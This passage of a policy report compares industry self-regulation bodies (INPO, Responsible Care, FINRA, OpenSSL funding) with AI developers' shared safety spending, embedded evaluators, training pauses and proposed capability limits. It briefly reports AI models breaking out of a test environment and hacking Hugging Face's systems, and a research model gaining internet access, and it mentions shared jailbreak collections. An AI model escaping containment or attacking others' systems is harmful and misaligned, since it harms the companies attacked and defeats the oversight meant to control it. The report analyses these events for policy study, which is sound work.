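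The NRC backs up INPO with its power to order a plant to close. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it makes sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which inspected both times and once ordered a shutdown.

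Membership also brings private benefits. INPO's budget comes to at most $1.2 million a year for each of the 94 reactors in operation. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. If membership prevented one such shutdown per reactor every eight years, it would pay for itself even without any benefit to the industry's reputation.

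### How much of the improvement INPO caused

American reactors run more reliably now than when INPO began. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and have stayed at around 90 percent since. Safety systems have also become more dependable, and fewer plants receive INPO's lower ratings.

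Researchers cannot compare INPO members with non-members, because every utility joined. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and several weak plants closed. The largest rise in output came in the 1990s, more than ten years after INPO was founded. In the late 1990s many states began to deregulate electricity, and almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the merging of plants under fewer owners were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance.

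Output is also a rough guide to safety, since a company can keep a reactor running when it should stop for repairs. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The cavity had been growing for years without INPO or the NRC noticing it. INPO then started special visits to look for this kind of corrosion.

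The absence of another meltdown in the United States since 1979 is weaker evidence than it seems. If meltdowns happened at random, on average once every 20 years, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of none in those 47 years.

INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). A 1998 MIT study modeled INPO's effect and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to its work, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

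INPO's next test is whether it can recruit the new companies that want to build small reactors. Only one of the nine in a federal pilot programme has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some have no operating plant yet and may join later, and one says it cannot commit until it knows how the NRC will oversee small reactors. But a start-up that stays out can benefit from the industry's reputation while adding to the risk of an accident that would destroy that reputation. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh justifies partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The NRC would then be relying more on INPO when INPO may need its help to bring in newcomers.

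### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier, and most did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care and required all members to adopt it.

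Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes", for example, but decided for itself how large the reduction should be. It also graded its own progress. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so.

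King and Lenox tested whether this was enough by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that US law requires factories to report. King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighting them by toxicity so that one pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then estimated how much a plant with the same number of employees in the same part of the industry would normally emit, and classed a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more. This method avoids treating a company as careless just because it is large or its products are hard to make cleanly.

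Large companies, well-known companies and companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. The largest had the most reputation to lose, so their joining fits the theory of alliances. Those that polluted more than expected may have joined to appear cleaner than they were, since the public could not easily tell a member that had changed its practices from one that had only signed the code.

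After joining, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to the norm for their type of plant. The difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so this stricter test relied on few cases. They were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

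Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members did not. Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, and so helped the environment without changing its own members. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look more polluting at the start. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6 percent cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it can't settle these questions because it doesn't compare members with other companies.

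Later research covering the years up to 2001, which accounted for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, found worse results for pollution. Members' plants emitted about 16 percent more than they would have without membership. Membership did appear to reduce accidents, however. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, but its true size is uncertain.

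The joint product model would predict this contrast between accidents and pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company gains directly from good advice on preventing one. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. An AI coalition that only exchanged advice might similarly reduce failures that embarrass the developer but do little about risks to the public.

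### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox suspected that the programme needed penalties, imposed by outsiders who knew enough to judge a company's performance. The association moved towards this by requiring every member, from 2005, to have an outside auditor certify that it followed the programme. A federal report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to bring about the reform, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

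*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification had no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

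Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, particularly on accidents, which are rare. The auditors may also have been checking the wrong thing. They certified management systems, checking, for example, whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing targets, but a company can have excellent procedures and still set modest targets. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, watch a crew handle an emergency, and their score affects how much the company pays for insurance. For AI, an auditor who confirms that a developer has a safety policy may add little unless someone also tests the developer's models and a bad result has consequences for the developer.

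### FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) deals with free riding through compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the American public to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, far too many to rely on the personal pressure that works among a few dozen utility executives. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies have modeled their planned body on FINRA.

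FINRA's members fund it through fees based on each firm's revenue, number of registered staff and trading, so a large bank pays far more than a small broker. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, FINRA's largest fine to date, and ordered the company to pay customers about $13 million as well. FINRA can also expel a firm, which effectively puts it out of business. To limit the temptation to fine firms for revenue, FINRA does not use fines for staff pay.

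The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules, and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI industry body seeking the power to bar a developer from the market would probably also need a government agency to review its decisions.

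Compulsory membership ensures that firms pay for an industry body, but not that it supervises them well. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, the largest of its kind ever. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that its staff had also missed chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford, despite several warnings. The SEC failed in both cases too, so a public regulator would not necessarily have done better.

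Misconduct also remains common among the people FINRA oversees. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had misconduct records between 2005 and 2015, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. They could do this research because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, whereas INPO's secrecy would prevent similar research.

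Many critics worry more about who controls the body. FINRA's rules give public members more board seats than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reports continuing concern that public members may develop their own conflicts of interest and shift the board's attention away from the public. It also compares industry-funded AI testing with credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that industry fund shared testing equipment but not the standards themselves. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, accepts a limited role for self-regulators in AI but warns against a system that protects a few established companies.

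### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

INPO and FINRA mainly supply assurance. Shared safety research is more like OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between computers. Anyone can copy it, and by 2014 it was commonly used by the server software that ran about two thirds of the world's active websites. Banks, governments and the largest technology companies depended on it.

Hardly any of the companies that relied on OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, paid for it. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote in 2014 that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work for individual customers brought in more, but the project's income had never reached $1 million in a year, and only one developer worked on it full time. Customers paid for features they wanted, which left the dull work of checking old code unfunded.

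In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon revealed a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a short message to repeat and overstate the message's length. The server would send back the message along with whatever came next in its memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw was a single missing check that had been in the published code for two years, and it exposed roughly half a million websites that browsers treated as secure.

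Ordinary users responded with about $9,000 in donations within a week. Later that month the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced a fund for neglected projects. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or at least $3.9 million in total. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit.

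Each company could easily have pledged $100,000 at any time, and the benefit of secure encryption was enormous, so OpenSSL was close to being a good that any one of them would have gained from funding alone. Many may not have realised how little money the project had until Heartbleed, when they all found out at once. The foundation then gave them a place to send money and a list of rivals who were also paying. It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most.

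Google also began to maintain its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, which suited its products better. Others can read and use that code, but Google does not promise to keep it suitable for them. Google, the largest beneficiary, thus spent a good deal on security in a form it could control.

The new money covered only some of the software that companies share. In December 2021 a severe flaw was disclosed in Log4j, another free and widely used program, which volunteers maintained. The following May, the Linux Foundation and its partners published a two-year plan to improve open-source security, at a cost of about $150 million. Six companies initially pledged a little over $30 million. Contributions had risen greatly since 2014, but they still came mostly after a disaster and fell well short of what the organisers thought necessary.

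### Features of the bodies that worked

| Body | Who must take part | Who pays | Who checks | What a laggard risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nobody by law, but all nuclear utilities belong | Members, by number of sites and reactors | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Dearer insurance, pressure from peers, action by the NRC |
| Responsible Care | Members of the trade association | Each company, for its own improvements | The company itself, and outside auditors from 2005 | Very little in its first decade |
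| FINRA | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Members, by revenue, staff and trading | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| OpenSSL | Nobody | Donors and customers, then a group of large companies | Anyone who reads the code | Nothing |

INPO and FINRA both charge dues by formula, inspect their members, can make poor performance expensive, and are backed by a government agency. Responsible Care's members shared a reputation and met regularly, but for years the program had neither inspections nor penalties. Adding auditors without a clear penalty seems to have made little difference, which is consistent with most of the laboratory results on punishment.

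The organisation's purpose may also matter. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power because it thinks this would damage its credibility. The chemical association began by protecting its members from harmful regulation, and it could serve them by improving the public's opinion of the industry whether or not pollution fell. An AI body that both lobbies for developers and judges their safety would be similarly tempted to improve their reputation without making them safer.

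INPO also had advantages that an AI coalition lacks. In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to each other. They ran similar reactors and had decades to learn what a well-run plant looks like. Some utilities now compete and still share information through INPO. This suggests that a safety body can survive competition once its members depend on it, though starting one among fierce rivals may be harder.

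These comparisons rest on very few cases, and researchers did not choose them at random. INPO attracted attention because it seemed to succeed, while a body that collapsed after two years would have left few records. Other industries may have tried dues, inspections and peer pressure and still failed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the co-chairman of the presidential commission said it might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety the next year, but placed it inside its main lobbying organisation. Researchers have studied it far less than INPO.

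Good data on industry safety bodies are rare. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

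## What AI developers have put into shared safety work

AI developers are not required to report what they spend on safety. The nearest thing to data on how they share the cost comes from a few joint funds and alliances. Their organisers usually name the contributing companies and sometimes give a total, but seldom reveal how much each company gave. The main exception is OpenAI's grant of £5.6 million to a British research fund.

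### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six pay fees and have a seat on the board. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum spent between 55 and 61 percent of its budget on programmes and most of the rest on administration.

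The Forum's published accounts do not show how the members divide the fees. If all six paid the same in 2025, each paid $500,000, which would be a heavier burden for Anthropic than for Google. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules require new members to promise at least three years of financial support. This prevents a company from paying for one year, learning what the others know and leaving.

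INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, has a budget more than 35 times the Forum's revenue, and much of that budget pays for inspecting power plants. The Forum has no inspectors and mainly writes guidance, supports research and helps its members exchange information.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). The update gives no count of reports by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether one member supplies most of the warnings and the rest mainly read them.

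The Forum also plans to try sharing information with AI companies that are not members. Free access would give those companies less reason to join, but a warning that stops an attack on a non-member's model may also protect members.

Developers have agreed more easily on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in late 2026, scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to find and to use. Executives from five of the Forum's six members publicly endorsed it. A common rating scale is a coordination good, and a company gives up little by adopting one.

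### Two funds for outside research

The Forum's four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for research outside the companies. Three foundations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The Forum puts the fund's size at $12 million but does not list individual gifts. The four companies therefore gave an average of at most $3 million each.

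The AI Safety Fund first awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. In November 2025 it awarded another $5.2 million to 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money, at most $2.8 million, on narrowly defined projects. The donors appear to have paid in once, unlike the governments that have financed the Montreal Protocol's fund for decades.

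One early grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and safety teams at any company can use it, whether or not the company helped pay for it.

Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's named donors. This is weak evidence of free riding, because neither company had joined the Forum when the fund began.

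The larger fund is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Amazon and Anthropic contributed computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI, Microsoft and several other backers joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, part of it from governments. OpenAI gave about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms Microsoft's support but doesn't give an amount.

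Gifts of computing power are hard to compare with cash. A company might value a gift at the $5 million a customer would have paid, even if providing it cost only $2 million, or almost nothing if the machines would otherwise have been idle. A fair comparison of donors' burdens would use what each gift cost the donor.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company funds work it does not control. Its own researchers concentrate on problems that require frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories that might matter if today's methods stop working. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of specialisation to NATO. OpenAI had no influence over which projects received grants, so it gained little beyond goodwill and access to results that its rivals can also read.

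The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. Some of the other 41 may have been weak, but good researchers could probably have used more money. The institute said it would open a second round in the summer of 2026. Its *The Alignment Project* page later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

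### The sums beside the companies' budgets

These amounts are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale reports $16.3 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The AI Safety Fund, counting all its donors, equals 0.07 percent of that. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion over several years in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The fund's donors have together given about $15 for every million dollars of those commitments.

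A low total does not by itself prove underprovision, because exploratory research can be cheap and companies do much safety work internally. But a developer with much to lose should be willing to pay for even a slight reduction in danger. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and an accident anywhere in the industry would destroy it. Research that lowered the chance of such an accident by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $5 million to that company alone.

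If the largest developers believed that shared research improved safety at that price, they would have good reason to fund much more of it without waiting for anyone else. They may doubt that outside research is so effective, prefer to spend the money on their own teams, or expect others to pay, and their contributions to the joint funds don't show which.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies, to build free security tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A few days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safety filters on American models blocked some of the work. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members,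 including Amazon, and on 2 September NVIDIA handed it to the Linux Foundation.

Members contribute their own software, and the alliance has published no budget or dues. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists contributions including NVIDIA's software for restricting what an agent can do, Microsoft's tools for testing models by attacking them, and a safety classifier from the French developer Mistral. Many of these are joint products, which benefit the contributor as well as others. For example, free tools that run on a company's own machines protect users and also help NVIDIA sell chips.

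The members would also gain if governments did not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* urges regulators not to place blanket restrictions on these models. A company may therefore have joined to influence policy, promote its software or make agents safer, so the number of members is a poor measure of how much new safety work the alliance has produced.

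The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would create a more clearly public good. Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses to the exchange, which would warn those affected and publish the general lessons. Anyone could follow the lessons, including companies that never reported anything. INPO avoids this free riding by requiring every member to report. So far, the alliance has published its plan for comment.

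*NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent from the alliance's launch, for unclear reasons. The technology news site The Stack reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members. They may object to the campaign for open models, since both mainly sell access to closed ones.

All three had already contributed to similar work elsewhere, which judging companies by their membership in one alliance would miss. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two subsidiaries, Google DeepMind and GitHub, for the security of free software. That is more than three times the $3.9 million that companies pledged after Heartbleed in 2014. In June the three also joined Akrites, a shared team that the Linux Foundation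 says will repair and disclose flaws in important free software.

### Whether the largest developers give most

The table shows which of seven large American developers the organisers of each effort have named as contributors.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Free software grants, March 2026 | Akrites | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
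| Amazon | Yes | No | Computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Computing power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Sum not published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | £5.6 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If size is measured by revenue, the table gives the exploitation hypothesis little support. OpenAI made the largest gift whose amount was published, although Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have far more revenue. Anthropic, also much smaller than those four, took part in five of the six efforts, while Meta took part in one.

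The pattern fits better if a large member is one that values the good highly, as Olson and Zeckhauser intended. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on AI, so a disaster that turned the public against AI could ruin them, while Amazon would still have its shops and Meta its social networks. But as with Lithuania's defence spending, this explanation requires measuring how much each company values safety without relying on its contributions.

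Counting memberships also leaves out safety work that a company does on its own. Meta has published tools that anyone can use, such as Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. Google may spend more on safety research inside Google DeepMind than all the joint funds combined. A company that contributes on its own may look like a free rider in a table like this one.

No public record shows a developer cutting its safety spending because a rival had raised its own. The closest candidate is the AI Safety Fund, whose founders seem to have let it run down while the Alignment Project, a larger fund with government money, did similar work. Yet OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, probably more than it had given the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI and Microsoft also joined the Alignment Project after Anthropic and Amazon had, which looks more like people matching each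 other's contributions in a public goods game than like allies spending less when others spend more.

### What developers spend on their own safety work

Joint funds are probably a small part of what developers spend on safety, but there are no comparable public figures for the rest. No leading developer regularly publishes its total safety budget, the number of its safety staff or the share of its computing power used for safety work.

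The best recent clue is OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's work, it would use 20 of every 120 units of computing power, or about 17 percent of the total. The share is lower if it covers only some of the work.

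This is a substantial expense, but it covers monitoring of OpenAI's own models rather than research that others can use. Developers' pledges are not a reliable record of what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received it.

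Published papers are easier to count than spending, though one paper can cost ten thousand dollars and another ten million. Anthropic was smaller than Google and OpenAI when it wrote most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, which is further evidence that revenue does not determine who contributes.

Staff and paper counts are also becoming worse measures of effort as AI systems take over more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day and run more experiments. Two safety teams of 50 people could do very different amounts of work if one had ten times the computing power for its agents. Computing power used for safety research would be a better measure, provided companies agreed on what to count.

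### Independent ratings

Two organisations rate developers from the outside, but neither measures spending. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, which became harder with new questions on monitoring and other topics, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

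The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on evidence such as their policies, tests and public statements. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The institute's *Wrapping up 2025* concludes that none of the companies had presented an explicit plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

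These grades roughly match the pattern in the joint funds, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of much larger companies. But a careful company may get a poor grade because it discloses little, and a company with good policies may not follow them. The ratings also don't measure whether a company does less because others do more.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. This provides assurance that others can partly check, unlike a company's own report on its models. The developer gives up staff time and some secrecy, and it may lose much more if the evaluators find a reason to delay a release.

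In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the non-profit METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements. The evaluators examine whether models behave as intended and how well safeguards and monitoring work. Each has an agreed scope and works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conversations with employees, disputes and conflicts of interest. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential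 information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, others with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope, on site |
| Publication | No veto, narrow redactions | Independent, with redactions and possible delays |

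The reviewer's right to publish determines how much other people benefit. INPO's reports stay confidential, but if METR publishes a serious weakness in Anthropic's methods, rivals can check their own models for it without giving outside reviewers access. A request to delay publication matters most just before a release, when a report could still change what the developer does.

Bank examiners also answer to a government that can penalise the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop. A developer that dislikes the findings could let these voluntary arrangements lapse, although doing so publicly would be embarrassing.

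OpenAI's announcement came a month after Anthropic's. Free riding would predict that OpenAI would make no such announcement and rely on its rival's openness to reassure the public about the whole industry. Rivalry may explain the timing better, because once one developer has outside evaluators, customers and politicians can ask why another does not. Both companies may also have been responding to the same alarming events that summer, in which case neither influenced the other.

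Evaluators are in short supply. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and received $13.6 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. This small organisation now works inside both companies. Its experience at one can improve its work at the other, which is a shared benefit, but the hours its staff spend at one company are not available to another. A third developer that wants equally good evaluators may have to help train them.

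### OpenAI's pauses

Developers also contribute by accepting delays, which are often their most expensive contribution. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing power and a pause leaves a tenth of it idle for 11 days, the idle machines cost it about $30 million, ten times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025. The cost is lower if the developer moves the machines to other work and higher if the pause loses it customers.

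On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the company was also slowing the release of new models over concerns about security and alignment. Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin.

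A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training no longer has live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses were real safety investment, but it is doubtful that they count as contributions to a common good. OpenAI was repairing faults in its own systems about a month after its models had attacked another company, and it stood to lose a great deal from a worse incident. The pauses may have protected others, but they seem to have mainly served OpenAI's own interests. OpenAI also did not make either pause conditional on its rivals doing the same.

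Anthropic's decision to carry on does not show free riding either, since nothing public suggests that it relaxed its precautions in response. It may have judged that its models did not have the same problem. Determining whether rivals used the pauses to catch up would require knowing how much computing power they devoted to training before, during and after the pauses.

### Offers to slow down together

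In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

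The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Developers could also stay within the limit while improving their models through more reinforcement learning.

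As with NATO's 2 percent target, some members might therefore comply in name only. A broader set of tests would be harder to evade but also harder to agree on, because each developer would favour the tests on which its own models looked least dangerous.

So far Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to restrain themselves only if others do too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

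Conditional offers can be useful. In the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, volunteers who refused to proceed unless everyone joined often got full participation. But a company gives up nothing until the others accept its offer, so it can safely make a generous one if it expects them to refuse. Anthropic did make a small contribution by publishing the perplexity figures, which gave rivals information about its progress before they had agreed to anything.

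### Figures that would allow a real test

A proper test for free riding would start with each company's contributions to each joint fund, both in cash and in kind, with in-kind contributions valued at cost. The companies already know these figures, and publishing them would reveal few commercial secrets. The figures would show which company contributed most, but not whether any company had reduced its own safety spending to contribute.

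To show how much each contributes to shared safety work, developers would have to report their safety spending every year under a common definition, as NATO's members do for defence spending. The accounts should separate research that others can use from work that mainly protects the company's own products, and list the money, staff and computing power used for each. An outside auditor would have to check them. Anthropic's planned share sale will bring it under stricter reporting rules, but those rules do not require companies to list safety spending separately.

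Even good accounts would take years to become useful. Six developers reporting once a year would produce only 30 observations in five years, and all six would be reacting to the same accidents and new laws. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, by comparison, had more than four decades of data on 27 NATO members. Quarterly figures would help, as would a record of why each budget changed. The most informative change would be a large cut at one developer for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a failed share sale or a new chief executive.

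## What governments have put into joint AI testing and research

Governments publish more about their AI safety spending than companies do. Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Each pays for its own institute, much as NATO's members pay for their own forces.

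After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members dropped the word "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's new role as coordinator. The network now concentrates on measurement, perhaps because members can agree on how to measure an AI system even when they disagree about how dangerous it is.

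The network's members completed their first joint guidance at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. A dangerous model can look harmless if the tester uses it badly. Singapore, Canada and France also published their own papers. The French paper discusses what to test first when money, time and computing power are short. Any evaluator can follow this advice without paying for it, so the network's written work is a public good.

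### Budgets, staff and legal powers

The most reliable figures are British and American. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30 (DSIT, 2025). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing power.

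The American member, renamed twice, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave CAISSI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year.

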